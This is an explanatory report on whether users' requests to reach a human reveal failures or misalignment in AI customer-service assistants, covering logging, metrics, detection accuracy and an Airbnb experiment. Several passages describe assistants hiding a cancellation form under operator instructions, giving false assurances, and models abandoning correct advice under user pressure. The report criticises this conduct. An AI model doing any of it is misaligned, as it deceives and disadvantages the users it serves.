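# Requests for a human as a measure of whether AI assistants fail their users

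## What a request for a human might reveal

A request for a human is when a user asks an automated assistant to let them deal with a person instead, whether in words, by pressing a key or by clicking a button. Suppose a customer tells an online shop's chat assistant that her parcel never came and she wants a refund. The assistant replies with a link to the courier's tracking page, which lists the parcel as delivered. She writes that she has seen the page and it is wrong. The assistant sends the link again and offers her a voucher for her next order. She then types, "Can I just talk to someone?"

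This report examines the claim that behaviour like hers, collected from real use, exposes failures that both pre-release tests and satisfaction surveys miss. In the weaker version of the claim, her request is a sign of assistant failure, meaning a conversation in which the assistant did not solve a problem the user brought to it, whatever the cause. In the stronger version, it is a sign of misalignment with users, meaning that the assistant acted against, or without regard to, what the user was trying to achieve, rather than lacking the ability to help. She would type the same six words whether the shop's assistant had no means of issuing refunds or the shop had told it to push vouchers and keep refunds for people who persist.

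There is a decent argument that tests miss such things. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 documented incidents involving deployed AI systems. They point out that the standard safety tests fix the user's role and then score the model's behaviour. The score cannot reflect what the user knew, or whether she could stop the system or undo the result, because those depend on how a company set the system up. Their criticism is of safety tests for systems that act on a user's behalf, but it also applies to customer service. A tester who writes a refund scenario also decides what counts as solving it, while a real customer has her own view of that.

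Surveys have a different weakness because people choose whether to answer them. Vonage, a company that sells telephone systems, warns that very satisfied and very dissatisfied customers are the most likely to respond, and that people who have just finished a long call may not bother. Vonage gives no figures, but the claim is plausible. Behaviour can be observed without asking users to respond. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) lists what users do when a conversation goes badly: they cancel, interrupt, rephrase, show frustration, or leave without finishing.

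Many users, however, give no visible sign that the assistant has failed them. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used an AI model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model marked 62,557 as failures of some kind. The user gave no overt sign of trouble in 79% of these, the trouble was visible in 12%, and 9% were mixed. Many of these conversations consisted of a single message, so the user had no chance to object. Among the longer ones, the share with no overt sign was lower, but still 50%. These users also had no staff member to ask for, so the figures don't indicate how many would have asked if they could.

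### The parties and what users do

The refund conversation involves three parties. The user has the problem. The assistant is an automated system, such as a language-model chatbot or voice agent, that talks with users in text or speech. The operator is the company or public body that deploys the assistant and sets its instructions. The operator also decides whether users can reach a person and how long they wait, pays that person's wages, and usually keeps the only record of what happened. It is therefore far from neutral about its own figures.

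Users turn away from an assistant in three ways that an operator can record:

- A **request for a human** is the user's own act of asking, and it counts whether or not the operator grants it.
- An **opt-out** means declining the assistant before using it, or switching it off.
- **Abandonment** means leaving without a confirmed solution and without asking for a human. Confirmation can come from the user's word or from a record, such as a refund issued.

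Abandonment is the loosest of these measures. It includes the customer who gives up in disgust and the one who finds her parcel halfway through the conversation and closes the window without saying so.

### What a choice can reveal

Economists have long tried to read what people want from what they do. The older theory explained purchases by utility, an inner satisfaction that nobody could observe. Writing in the journal *Economica* in 1938, Paul Samuelson complained that even theories that had supposedly dropped the idea still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed to start from choices alone. Suppose a shopper buys a basket of goods *x* at prices *p*, when another basket *y* would have cost her no more:

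*p · y ≤ p · x*

Revealed preference is what a person's choices among available options show about what they want. If a shopper buys *x* when she could have afforded *y*, her purchase reveals that she prefers *x* to *y*. The theory requires her to be consistent, so she must not buy *y* on another day when she could afford *x*. Her purchase reveals nothing about goods she could not afford.

A customer who asks the shop's AI assistant for a human reveals that, given what she believes at that moment, she would rather wait for a person than continue with the assistant. Her request doesn't show how good either option is. She might leave a competent assistant because she expects a person to bend the rules.

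People's choices can also differ from their interests. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes the preferences that would explain a person's behaviour from those that represent her actual interests. It names five circumstances in which the two tend to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices that spread costs and benefits over time. Most of these can occur in a chat with an AI assistant. A user's choice there is good evidence of her interests only if four conditions hold, any of which can fail: a person was available, the user knew it, she could reach that person without too much effort, and she had adequate information about her options.

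**Availability.** A service may have no staff at night, and some have none at any hour. A user who stays with the assistant when no person is available has not shown that they prefer it. Sometimes a service offers a handover to a human, but it does not work. Wang and colleagues assigned 42 of their 695 incidents to a category in which someone recognised a problem and tried to stop the system, override it or hand over to a human, but did not regain control. The category mixes failed handovers with failed stop commands, and the incidents come from public reports, so we cannot use the figure to estimate how often handovers fail in ordinary service.

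Users cannot choose an option they have not heard of. Operators can leave the option of a human out of the menu, or hide it with a dark pattern, a design that steers users away from a choice they would otherwise make. Even users who know about it may take whatever comes first. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed the default for their retirement savings plans. When new employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% were enrolled six months after being hired. When the companies enrolled them automatically and let them leave, between 86% and 96% were enrolled at that point. This difference is not evidence that employees felt differently about retirement. An assistant that answers first is also a default, and some of the users who stay with it have not really chosen it.

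**Effort.** Reaching a person costs time and patience, and users pay that cost before they see any benefit. Beshears and colleagues have a small calculation about investment that fits a queue well. Suppose the wait costs the customer 4 units of annoyance and the refund, which arrives later, is worth 6. Suppose also that she gives everything in the future half the weight she gives the present. On Monday she plans to call on Tuesday. The wait and the refund both lie ahead, so she halves both and the plan looks worthwhile:

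*−½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1*

On Tuesday the wait is happening now, and she halves only the refund:

*−4 + ½ × 6 = −1*

The customer hangs up, although the day before she had judged that the refund was worth the wait. An analyst who concluded that it was not worth the wait to her would be contradicting that judgement.

**Information.** This condition can fail in two opposite ways. According to ICMI's *IVR Myths Busted*, a call-centre trade article, some callers press zero at the main menu because they assume the automated system cannot do what they need, when they could have finished the task there before anyone picked up. They ask for a human before the system has tried the task. In the reverse case, which Potts and Sudhof call the confidence trap, the assistant gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. For example, a customer wrongly told that refunds expire after seven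 days may leave without asking for a human because she doesn't know the answer was wrong.

Fewer users ask for a person than would want one when no staff are available, when users don't know they can ask, or when asking takes a lot of time or effort. Poor information can raise or lower the count, so the number of requests is not a reliable minimum or maximum for the number of failures. The count can also change when any of these conditions changes, even if the assistant answers exactly as it did before.

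### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman sorted such behaviour another way in 1970. People who find that an organisation is serving them worse can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for something better, which he called voice.

A request for a human is a form of voice, because the customer stays with the shop and tells it that she wants something else. It may also be an exit from the assistant. The request may say little, sometimes only the word "agent" typed four times, but an analyst can read the earlier conversation to see what the assistant did just before it. An opt-out is an exit from the assistant, though not necessarily from the shop. A customer who opts out before the first message provides no evidence about how the assistant would have handled her current problem, but she may be reacting to how it handled her last one.

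Users who abandon a conversation may leave the shop altogether, and their behaviour is the hardest to interpret because they don't say why they left. *TRACE* (2026), a system that searches conversation records for dissatisfied users, nevertheless treats an abrupt end to a session as an explicit sign of dissatisfaction. It gives this a weight of 1.0, the same as a thumbs-down, while repeating a question in different words gets at most 0.8. This weighting is reasonable for choosing conversations to inspect, but a count of failures based on it would include everyone who got an answer and then left abruptly.

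Leaving a service also requires an alternative. A shopper can buy from another shop, but a person claiming a state benefit cannot choose another benefits office and may have to come back or keep asking. Equal rates of abandonment at a shop and at a public agency therefore need not mean the same thing.

### Why call centres began to count

Operators of automated phone systems were counting requests for a human long before chatbots. Interactive voice response, the technology behind "press 1 for billing", plays recorded prompts and responds to the caller's key presses or speech. Many call centres had adopted it by the early 1990s. McKinsey's *Getting the best customer service from your IVR* states that the primary goal of such systems is to reduce call-centre costs, and describes callers who repeatedly press zero or say "agent" without listening to the options. These callers reached staff whose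 time the system was meant to save.

Peterson and Suhm (2005), in *Apparatus and method for quantifying an automation benefit*, a patent held by a Verizon company, show how the accounting worked. They put the cost of staff at no less than four times all other call-centre costs combined. So they valued a menu in a single unit, the seconds of staff time it saved per call:

*total benefit = Σᵢ fᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Bⱼ*

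Here *fᵢ* is the share of calls that follow pattern *i*. *Aᵢⱼ* is 1 if the menu completes task *j* in those calls and 0 if not, and *Bⱼ* is the number of seconds a member of staff would have spent on the task. In their example, a caller who keyed in an account number and heard some useful information before going through to staff saved 55 seconds. Only 1% of calls followed this pattern, so it added about 0.6 seconds to the average saving. Across all 3,636 calls, the patterns together saved an average of 13.4 seconds per call. The menu handled 2% of those calls from start to finish, and in 18.7% the caller hung up without useful information.

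Oddly, the formula does not count the caller's wasted time. A call in which the menu completes no task adds zero, whether the caller gave up or went straight to a person. Sending a caller to the wrong department carries a penalty, which lowered the average by 2.8 seconds in the example, but only because it wastes the time of the first staff member who answers.

Ordinary reports were even cruder. In *System and method for assessing a call center*, a companion patent filed on the same day, Peterson, Suhm and colleagues object that these reports counted every call that ended inside the menu as "resolved", even if the caller had learned nothing. The modern containment rate, the share of conversations that end without a transfer to a person, has the same problem.

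The same inventors, Peterson and Suhm, also used requests for a person to diagnose faults in the menu. They had analysts listen to whole calls and compare each caller's route through the menu with what the caller then told the staff. If a caller went through the same menu several times, asked for a person, and then wanted information that the menu already offered, the options were probably too numerous or too hard to understand. Some callers avoided the menu by pretending to have a rotary telephone, which cannot send key tones. Peterson and Suhm attributed both behaviours mainly to confusion, which they wanted to remove because it used up staff time.

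They then argued that the seconds saved could measure quality as well as cost, because the rate at which a menu completes tasks is also a standard measure of usability. This works only if the completed tasks are the ones people called about. In their example, the menu captured an account number in 41.5% of calls and delivered information in 3.1%. Typing in an account number saves the operator 15 seconds, but people hardly ever call to do that.

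## How to record and count the events

The old menu reports went wrong because they recorded only whether each call ended inside the menu. An operator who wants to learn from requests has to record three facts separately: whether the user asked for a person, whether she reached one, and whether anybody solved her problem. Commercial software often combines them.

Google Cloud's *Analytics*, the manual for a tool that companies use to build assistants, defines "Live Agent Handoff" as the number of conversations with a request for human escalation. The number comes from a signal that the assistant's designer places in the conversation, and Google Cloud suggests placing one where something has gone badly wrong. An assistant that gives up on its own therefore adds to the count of requests. Microsoft uses the same "implicit trigger" when a customer types "talk to agent" and when the assistant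 cannot work out what the customer wants.

Other records don't show whether the customer asked for a human. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 11,069 customer-service chats from Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, which an AI assistant handled while a human worker supervised. Monitoring software passed 4,879 chats to the worker because the problem was beyond the assistant, and 954 because the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. Workers stepped in on their own judgement in 1,362, and the remaining 3,874 had no escalation. Some customers presumably asked for a person, but the classification has no category for those requests, so it can't be used to calculate a request rate.

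### What to log

A good log has one row per conversation, with an entry for each request in that conversation. Each entry should record the turn number (a turn is one message from the user and the reply to it), the user's exact words or the button she pressed, the assistant's previous message, and its answer to the request. For the customer with the missing parcel, the entry would read: turn three, "Can I just talk to someone?", after a second tracking link and a voucher.

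The assistant's previous message is worth recording because it can look correct even when it doesn't help the user. In a worked example in Microsoft's *Topic escalation analysis*, analysts read ten conversations about order status that ended in escalation. In seven of them, the assistant had displayed the order information as designed, but the customer's package was missing. The analysts could not have learned this from a log that kept only the topic and outcome of each conversation.

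The log also needs to record whether the user or the assistant initiated the transfer to a person. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants with simulated callers, distinguishes a caller's request for a transfer from her agreement to one the assistant proposes. A caller who agrees might have been happy to continue with the assistant. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), assistants transferred 4.1% of calm simulated callers and 7.6% of angry ones, although none of them asked for a person and no task required one.

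An announced transfer may never be completed. According to Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness*, a session counts as "escalated" once the assistant reaches the transfer step, whether or not the user gets through to anyone. It is therefore worth recording when the user asked for a person, when the assistant announced a transfer, and when a person first replied. The user's wait is the time from the request to that reply. If the user hangs up in the queue, the log will have a time for the announcement but none for a reply.

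Finally, the log should record how the conversation ended and what kind of confirmation it is based on. A refund that appears in the payment records is better evidence than a customer saying "great, thanks". In *VAmoS Part Deux*, the callers were computer programs that had only assurances such as "your payment is recorded" to go on. They declared their goal met on 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of these (54.2%) failed a check. The share could be quite different for people, but real customers can't look inside the shop's database either.

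Re-contact, when the same user returns about the same problem within a set period, is a useful check on both. In Alibaba's logs, 43% of 680,676 chats were followed by re-contact within seven days. Human workers had handled most of the chats, and only 17% received a customer rating. To measure re-contact, an operator needs a stable user identifier and records that cover the whole period. Microsoft's standard tool keeps its session list for 28 days. The list gives each session's start, duration, number of messages, outcome, reason for the outcome, channel and rating. It doesn't show at which turn the user asked for a human or how long the user waited, so an operator has to collect those elsewhere.

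### Finding the requests

Key presses and button clicks are easy to count. Typed and spoken requests are harder, and many systems rely on a list of phrases to detect them. A thread on a developer forum for the call-centre software Genesys, *Update chat transfer trigger word*, gives examples from the software's built-in list, including "speak with human" and "escalate me to agent". An operator can switch the list off and train the assistant to recognise requests instead, but the assistant then misses any request made while it is waiting for a particular detail. If a customer answers "What is your order number?" with "just get me a person", the log records an invalid order number rather than a request for a human.

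Lists also vary in quality between languages. In *Agent escalation phrases in voice and digital bot flows* (2025), a Genesys user complained that one of the built-in Dutch phrases meant "put through to fox expert", which Dutch customers would be unlikely to type. The user suspected a translation from French, which is plausible, since *vos* is French for "your" and Dutch for "fox". If the rest of the list is as bad, a low request rate in the Netherlands may only mean that the software cannot recognise the requests.

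Recording spoken requests introduces further errors. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that speech recognition failed mostly on names, numbers and addresses. Callers who gave their phone number in the format the assistant had asked for had to repeat it, and more of them ended up with staff. The transcript may well include the words "speak to a person" but not the reason for them, because it shows a caller who kept giving the wrong number. Background noise can also add words the caller didn't say. In some of the *VAmoS* calls, the assistant mistook a broadcast playing in the room for the caller's voice and answered it. Operators that keep the audio as well as the transcript can check for both problems.

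A language model can pick up wordings that no list contains, but it also makes mistakes, which an operator can measure in two ways:

*precision = real requests flagged ÷ all conversations flagged*

*recall = real requests flagged ÷ all real requests*

Reading the flagged conversations measures the detector's precision, but not how many requests it missed. For this reason, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users question a chatbot's answers that included a human check of 650 labelled exchanges, reports only precision. To estimate recall, someone has to read a random sample of the unflagged conversations.

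With both figures, an operator can correct the count:

*real requests = conversations flagged × precision ÷ recall*

Suppose 10,000 conversations contain 1,500 requests, and a detector has 95% precision and 80% recall. It flags 1,263 conversations, which gives a request rate of 12.6% when the true rate is 15%. The 8,737 unflagged conversations contain the other 300 requests. A reviewer who reads 300 of the unflagged conversations will find about ten requests. From that she can conclude only that the detector missed somewhere between 140 and 530, so checking recall properly requires reading many more conversations.

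Detectors for frustration, or for conversations that ought to go to a person, measure something other than requests for a human, since a user may ask for a person while calm or never ask despite being furious. *Time to Transfer* (2020) set out the task of predicting when a chat should move to staff, for example because the chatbot is failing or the user is upset. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports precision and recall above 90% for an assistant's handovers, but its automated frustration ratings agreed with human ones only about 60% of the time.

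### An invented log of 10,000 conversations

Suppose the online shop records 10,000 conversations in a month. Each falls into exactly one of five groups:

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| User asked for a human and reached one | 1,200 |
| User asked for a human and did not reach one | 300 |
| Transfer without a request | 500 |
| Confirmed resolution by the assistant | 4,800 |
| User left silently, with no confirmed solution | 3,200 |

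In 300 of the 1,500 conversations with a request, the user asked in the very first message. If staff solve a problem after a transfer, the shop records that separately, so the 4,800 are the assistant's own work. The main rates follow directly:

| Rate | Formula | In the log |
|---|---|---|
| Request rate | conversations with a request ÷ all conversations | 1,500 ÷ 10,000 = 15% |
| Transfer rate | conversations that reach a person ÷ all conversations | 1,700 ÷ 10,000 = 17% |
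| Containment rate | conversations that end without a transfer ÷ all conversations | 8,300 ÷ 10,000 = 83% |
| Confirmed-resolution rate | conversations with a confirmed resolution ÷ all conversations | 4,800 ÷ 10,000 = 48% |

The same month can be reported as 83% containment or 48% confirmed resolution. Of the 8,300 contained conversations, 3,500 have no confirmed solution, and in 300 of those the person asked for a human and never got one. These unmet requests raise the containment rate, so the share of requests that lead to a transfer is also worth publishing. Here it is 1,200 ÷ 1,500, or 80%.

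Some of the 500 transfers without a request may have been appropriate. Microsoft gives the example of a bank customer who wants to send more than $25,000, which under a business rule always requires a person. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) labels such cases "appropriately transferred", separately from success, partial success and failure. The log would need a similar label before anyone could count how many of the 500 reflect badly on the assistant.

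**Deflection** is the slipperiest of the common rates. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, counts any conversation that does not end in escalation as deflected, so its deflection rate for the shop would be 83%, the same as containment. Salesforce, another software company, sets a stricter test: the customer must have solved the problem and must otherwise have sought help from staff. In that sense:

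*deflection rate = solved conversations whose users would otherwise have contacted staff ÷ all conversations*

The log does not contain the numerator of this formula, which depends on what people would have done without the assistant. Consortium for Service Innovation's *Measuring Self-Service Success* points out that customers who solve a problem themselves would not always have opened a case. If half of the 4,800 would have opened one, the deflection rate is 24%. Salesforce suggests counting people whom the software helps just as they are trying to contact staff, since they have already shown that they meant to do so. This is sensible, but it leaves out anyone who would have phoned the next day.

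Resolution rates vary most with how silent users are counted. In assistants that use Microsoft's generative mode, a session that times out with nothing awaiting the user's input counts as "resolved implied". That rule counts up to 3,200 more of the shop's conversations as successes, which can raise its resolution rate to as much as 80%. Microsoft's own documentation is inconsistent about when a session counts as abandoned. *Analytics considerations for Copilot Studio vs Dynamics 365 Omnichannel* sets the limit at 60 minutes from the start of the session, while Microsoft's page on effectiveness sets it at 30. An audit is needed to find out what happened to the silent users.

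Zendesk has a language model read a conversation before counting it as an "automated resolution", and each one counts against the operator's allowance. The model's verdict is better evidence than a timer, but it is not confirmation from the user or a record of a refund. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* reports that humans gave telecom calls an average of 0.84 on one measure, while two OpenAI models gave them about 0.48. Another model might give higher scores, and the shop would find out only by comparing that model's verdicts with its own payment records.

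### What to divide by

All the rates in the table are shares of all conversations. That is the right choice for estimating how many users want a person, but it is less suitable for judging the assistant's answers, because 300 users asked for a person before it had given any. Manning's *Planning for improvement*, a chapter from a handbook on chatbots, puts people who ask for a person or disconnect immediately in a separate category, "chatbot not wanted". Without those 300 users, the shop's request rate is 1,200 ÷ 9,700, or 12.4%. The shop should publish this rate alongside the rate for all conversations.

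Filters on a dashboard can change the denominator without anyone noticing. In Microsoft's example, 90 abandoned sessions on one day make up 35.6% of the total. For the day before, it shows 95 abandoned sessions as 60.5%, because someone has removed the escalated and unengaged sessions from the chart.

Counting requests per turn can also mislead, because the rate depends on the length of conversations. Google Cloud reports escalation by session but failures to understand by turn. Suppose the shop's conversations average four turns and nobody asks twice. The 1,500 requests then occur in 3.75% of 40,000 turns. If an update makes the assistant ask more questions, so that conversations average six turns, the rate falls to 2.5%, even though just as many people asked for a human and they had to answer more questions first.

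### When users ask

A request at turn two is a different event from a request at turn nine, so it helps to track the request rate through the conversation. But a conversation can end in other ways first, as when a customer gets a refund at turn one and so doesn't ask for a person at turn two. Medical statisticians call such endings competing risks. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) discusses breast cancer patients who die of other causes.

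The cumulative incidence is the share of all conversations in which the user has asked for a human by turn *k*. For this purpose, the first request counts as an ending:

*I(k) = Σⱼ hⱼ × Sⱼ₋₁*, with *hⱼ = dⱼ ÷ nⱼ*, summed over turns 1 to *k*

Here *nⱼ* is the number of conversations still open at turn *j*, and *dⱼ* is the number in which the user asks for a human at that turn, so *hⱼ* is the chance of a request among those still open. *Sⱼ₋₁* is the share of conversations that had not ended before turn *j*, whether by a request, a solution or a departure.

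Take 100 conversations. At turn one, 5 bring a request and 25 end in some other way, which leaves 70. At turn two, 7 of the 70 bring a request:

*turn one: 5/100 × 1 = 5%*

*turn two: 7/70 × 0.70 = 7%*

*I(2) = 5% + 7% = 12%*

This answer is expected, since 12 of the 100 people asked. The formula becomes useful when the log is missing the end of some conversations, for example because an analyst copied the data at midnight while people were still typing. Statisticians call these conversations censored. We can reasonably assume that their users would have gone on to ask about as often as anyone else, because the time of the copy is unrelated to their problems.

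The common error is to treat solutions and departures as censored too. The calculation then multiplies the chances of not asking at each turn:

*1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.10) = 14.5%*

This assumes that the 25 people who had already gone would have asked at turn two at the same 10% rate as those who stayed, which adds 2.5 requests that nobody made. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* describes such figures as probabilities in an ideal world where the other endings do not exist, which for the shop means that nobody solves a problem and nobody leaves. The assumption is also poor because a customer who already had her refund had no reason to ask, while one who left in disgust may have had more reason than most.

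The error can also reverse a comparison. Suppose an update solves 25 more of the 100 problems at turn one, and the same 5 and 7 people ask for a human. Only 45 conversations now reach turn two, so the chance of a request there is 7/45, or 15.6%. The cumulative incidence is still 12%, but the figure that treats other endings as censored rises from 14.5% to 19.8%. A manager who relied on that figure might withdraw a good update.

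The cumulative incidence of requests for a human can also mislead, because an update that drove users away at the first turn, before they asked, would lower it. The same chart should therefore show the cumulative incidence of solutions and of silent departures. At any turn, the three add up to the share of conversations that have ended, so a fall in one means a rise in another or in the share still open.

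### Airbnb's test

The choice of units makes a difference in one of the few randomised tests on this subject. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Airbnb replaced its support assistant. In the old version, one language model decided what to do and wrote the reply in a single step. In the new one, a large model makes the decisions, including whether to bring in a person, and a smaller model writes the replies. Early in the rollout, Airbnb randomly assigned 1,328 users to the old version and 1,346 to the new.

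| Measure | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that route the user to a person after a request | 5.60% | 3.08% |
| Replies that offer a person | 9.56% | 2.49% |
| Actual handoffs | 8.56% | 8.20% |

The first two rows are shares of turns. Both falls are statistically significant, with 95% intervals of −4.1 to −0.9 points for the first and −8.1 to −5.8 points for the second. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the new assistant talks less about bringing in a person, while just as many users reach one. They take this as evidence that it isn't keeping people who need help from reaching a person.

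The paper gives no denominator for the handoff rate. It can't be the 1,328 enrolled users, because no whole number of them comes to 8.56%. The paper also gives no confidence interval for the change in the rate. With 1,300 conversations in each group, the interval would run from about −2.5 to +1.8 percentage points, so handoffs could have fallen by more than a quarter. With 10,000 in each, it would run from about −1.1 to +0.4 points, and "roughly steady" would be a fair description.

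The handoff total also mixes different kinds of transfer. Airbnb has fixed rules that send some cases, such as identity checks and safety problems, to staff regardless of the user's request or the model's output. An appendix to the paper describes the steady figure as "user-initiated" handoffs, but the main text presents it as the overall rate. If it is the overall rate, handoffs after a user's request could have fallen while automatic ones rose.

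The larger gap is that the test counts replies and leaves out requests. The share of turns in the first row is a product:

*routing replies = turns with a request × share of those requests that the assistant grants*

The old figure of 5.60% could mean that users asked for a human in 7% of turns and the assistant granted 80% of the requests. The new figure of 3.08% could mean that users asked in only 3.85% of turns and the assistant still granted 80%. It could equally mean that users asked as often as before and the assistant granted only 44%. Fewer requests would be good news for Airbnb's users, but a lower rate of granting them would be the harm that the test was supposed to rule out.

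Other results in the paper support the favourable interpretation. Before the test, Airbnb replayed recorded conversations through both versions, and in nearly every case where the old version had routed a user to a person, the new one did too. This suggests that the new version grants requests about as readily, and is much stronger evidence than the steady handoff total. Longer conversations don't explain the fall either, since the two groups had similar numbers of turns (8,926 and 9,073) in a slightly later week with similar reductions.

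Over seven weeks and about 139,000 sessions in each group, escalation of both kinds fell by about 1.7 points and "self-solve" rose by about 1.8. This could mean that more people solved their problems without needing staff, but if "self-solve" partly means finishing without a person, it would rise as escalation fell whether or not more problems were solved.

Some of the evidence points the other way. Human reviewers listed missed escalation triggers among the most common errors of Airbnb's new assistant. Of the cases where the old version offered a person and the new one gave an answer instead, 12.9% concerned check-in or access to the property. The paper acknowledges that such cases can need a person even when a help article exists. An article about lockboxes may not be enough for a guest who is locked out at midnight.

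It seems more likely that Airbnb's users had less reason to ask for a human than that the assistant ignored their requests. Counting the requests in each group and recording whether each user reached a person would have tested this directly.

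## Which requests point to misalignment and which to other causes

Even an accurate count of requests doesn't show why people asked for a human. To find out, someone has to read the conversations and assign each request a cause. Depending on the cause, the shop might need a better model or might only need to delete one line of its instructions.

### Six causes

- **The assistant lacks the ability.** A customer asks which replacement lid fits her coffee machine. The assistant recommends one for a different machine, she points out the mistake, and it recommends the same lid again. She asks for a person.
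- **The assistant lacks the authority.** It agrees that a customer is owed $180 for a lost parcel, but it can approve refunds only up to $50. It tells him so, and he asks for someone who can approve the rest.
- **The assistant follows operator instructions against the user's interest.** A customer wants to cancel a subscription. The shop has told the assistant to answer with discounts and never to mention the cancellation form. After the third discount he types "human".
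- **A rule properly requires a person.** A customer reports that a heater caught fire. The assistant explains that the safety team has to take such reports, and she asks it to put her through.
- **The user simply prefers a person.** A customer writes, "I'd rather explain this to somebody." He wants to change a delivery address, which the assistant could have done in seconds.
- **The user hopes a person will bend a rule.** A customer wants to return shoes after 45 days, and the shop accepts returns for 30. The assistant states the rule correctly. He asks for a person because staff made an exception for him last year.

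Limits on an assistant's authority are easy to confuse with rules that properly require a person. One test is whether a careful operator would still want a person there if the assistant never made mistakes. In that case, the shop would probably drop the $50 limit, but it might still want a human to talk to someone whose heater caught fire.

The transcript often isn't enough to identify the cause. The customer with the missing parcel, for example, could have run into any of the first three causes. A coder also needs the assistant's instructions as they stood that day, the list of actions it could take, and the shop's policy. The coder can also replay the conversation up to her request with any instruction to push vouchers removed. If the assistant now offers a refund, the instruction was the cause, but if it sends the tracking link again, something else was. Replies vary from run to run, so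 the coder should replay the conversation several times both with and without the instruction.

When a request has more than one cause, the coder can record them all and mark as the main cause the one without which the user would most likely not have asked. If a user opens with "agent" and explains nothing, the coder records the cause as "cannot tell".

### Which causes count as failure or misalignment

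Suppose the shop's coders sort the 1,500 requests in the log as follows:

| Main cause | Requests | Assistant failure? | Misalignment with users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the ability | 420 | Yes | No, unless it conceals this |
| Lacks the authority | 330 | Yes | No, unless it conceals this |
| Operator instructions against the user | 120 | Yes | Yes |
| A rule requires a person | 150 | Yes, but an expected one | No |
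| Prefers a person | 180 | Only if the user had described the problem | No |
| Hopes a person will bend a rule | 60 | Disputed | No, if the assistant is truthful about the rule |
| Cannot tell | 240 | Unknown | Unknown |

The 240 unclear cases all come from the 300 users who asked in their first message. The other 60 gave a reason when they asked.

The burning heater counts as an assistant failure even though the assistant is not to blame, because the definition concerns only whether the assistant solved the problem. The customer still had to explain the fire twice. Marking these cases as expected keeps them in the count without suggesting that anyone should fix the assistant. The definition doesn't cover a user who asks for a person before describing any problem, because the assistant had nothing to solve. Experiments are better suited than logs to measuring how common such a preference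 for a person is.

An assistant that keeps offering discounts to a customer who is trying to cancel is working against him, whoever wrote the instruction, though the shop deserves most of the blame. Another objection is that this assistant is well aligned because it does what the shop wants, but that only makes it aligned with the shop.

In this invented log, the first four causes account for 1,020 requests (68%), and operator instructions account for 120 (8%). If the shop deleted its discount instruction and all 120 disappeared, the request rate would fall from 15% to 13.8%. A bad week for the courier could easily hide a change of that size. The overall request rate is therefore a poor way to monitor misalignment, even when every case leads to a request.

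### When the operator's refusal is legitimate

Taken literally, the definition of misalignment with users is too broad, because it would include every refusal. The assistant is stopping the man with the shoes from getting a refund, but a shop is entitled to a returns policy, and few people would say that a shop worker who applied it politely had turned against the customer.

A more workable test is whether the customer would object to the assistant's conduct if he could read its instructions and see everything it knew. The man with the shoes might still dislike the rule, but he would see that the assistant had hidden nothing from him. The subscriber would learn that the assistant had known about a cancellation form and not mentioned it.

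The test gives a less comfortable result if the shop suspects that someone paid with a stolen card, freezes the order, and tells the assistant not to explain why. An honest customer would be annoyed, but an explanation would also help thieves. The assistant can withhold the reason but still say that it can't discuss the order and tell the customer who can. Telling the customer that the order is "on its way" would be misalignment.

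Suppose instead that the shop tells the assistant to attempt every problem twice before connecting anyone to staff. This takes the customer a few extra minutes and may solve the problem, so it seems acceptable if the assistant is open about it, but not if the assistant falsely claims that no staff are available. An assistant can also mislead with a true statement. If the shoes are faulty and the law gives buyers longer than 30 days, quoting only the shop's policy leaves the customer believing that he has no claim.

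Giving in to users does not make an assistant aligned either. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with simulated users in several fields, including financial advice. In one case, a client challenged a correct recommendation without offering new facts. Of the 17 models that had given the preferred answer, 16 withdrew it. One of those 16, GPT-6 Astra, still received full marks for meeting the client's expressed needs. Similarly, an assistant that waived the 30-day rule whenever someone complained would please customers, at least until the shop reversed their refunds.

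### What Anthropic and OpenAI say operators may not do

An operator that builds its assistant on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI also gets the behaviour the company has tried to train into the model. Both companies publish documents describing that behaviour. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, includes a rule that applies directly to requests for a human. Anthropic's model, Claude, should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with in the operator's setting, even if it can't say why, so that they can seek help elsewhere. Claude should also never deceive users in ways that could really harm them or that they would object to.

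Under these rules, the shop may restrict Claude to orders and deliveries without explaining why, but it may not have Claude act as though cancellation were impossible.

In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a related rule that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is not doing so. It should not give a deliberately worse answer and imply that this is its best. Sending a second tracking link while knowing that refunds exist would break this rule. Claude should also usually be willing to help with ordinary requests outside the operator's stated subject, such as a general programming question when the operator's instructions concern customer service for one piece of software. A coder should therefore not assume that an assistant lacked authority just because nobody had explicitly granted it.

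On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current Model Spec, which is built around five values, including honesty and support for human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty covers being truthful about what the model does, and supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An assistant that hid the cancellation form would fall short on both.

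OpenAI also ranks instructions. The company sets the outer limits, developers (its word for operators) direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the model should give priority to instructions with higher authority when instructions conflict. If the shop says "offer a discount first" and the customer says "just cancel it", the shop's instruction takes priority unless a rule above both applies. The five values suggest that the assistant should at least tell the customer where he can cancel, but they are more general than Anthropic's rule, so a coder has to infer this from them.

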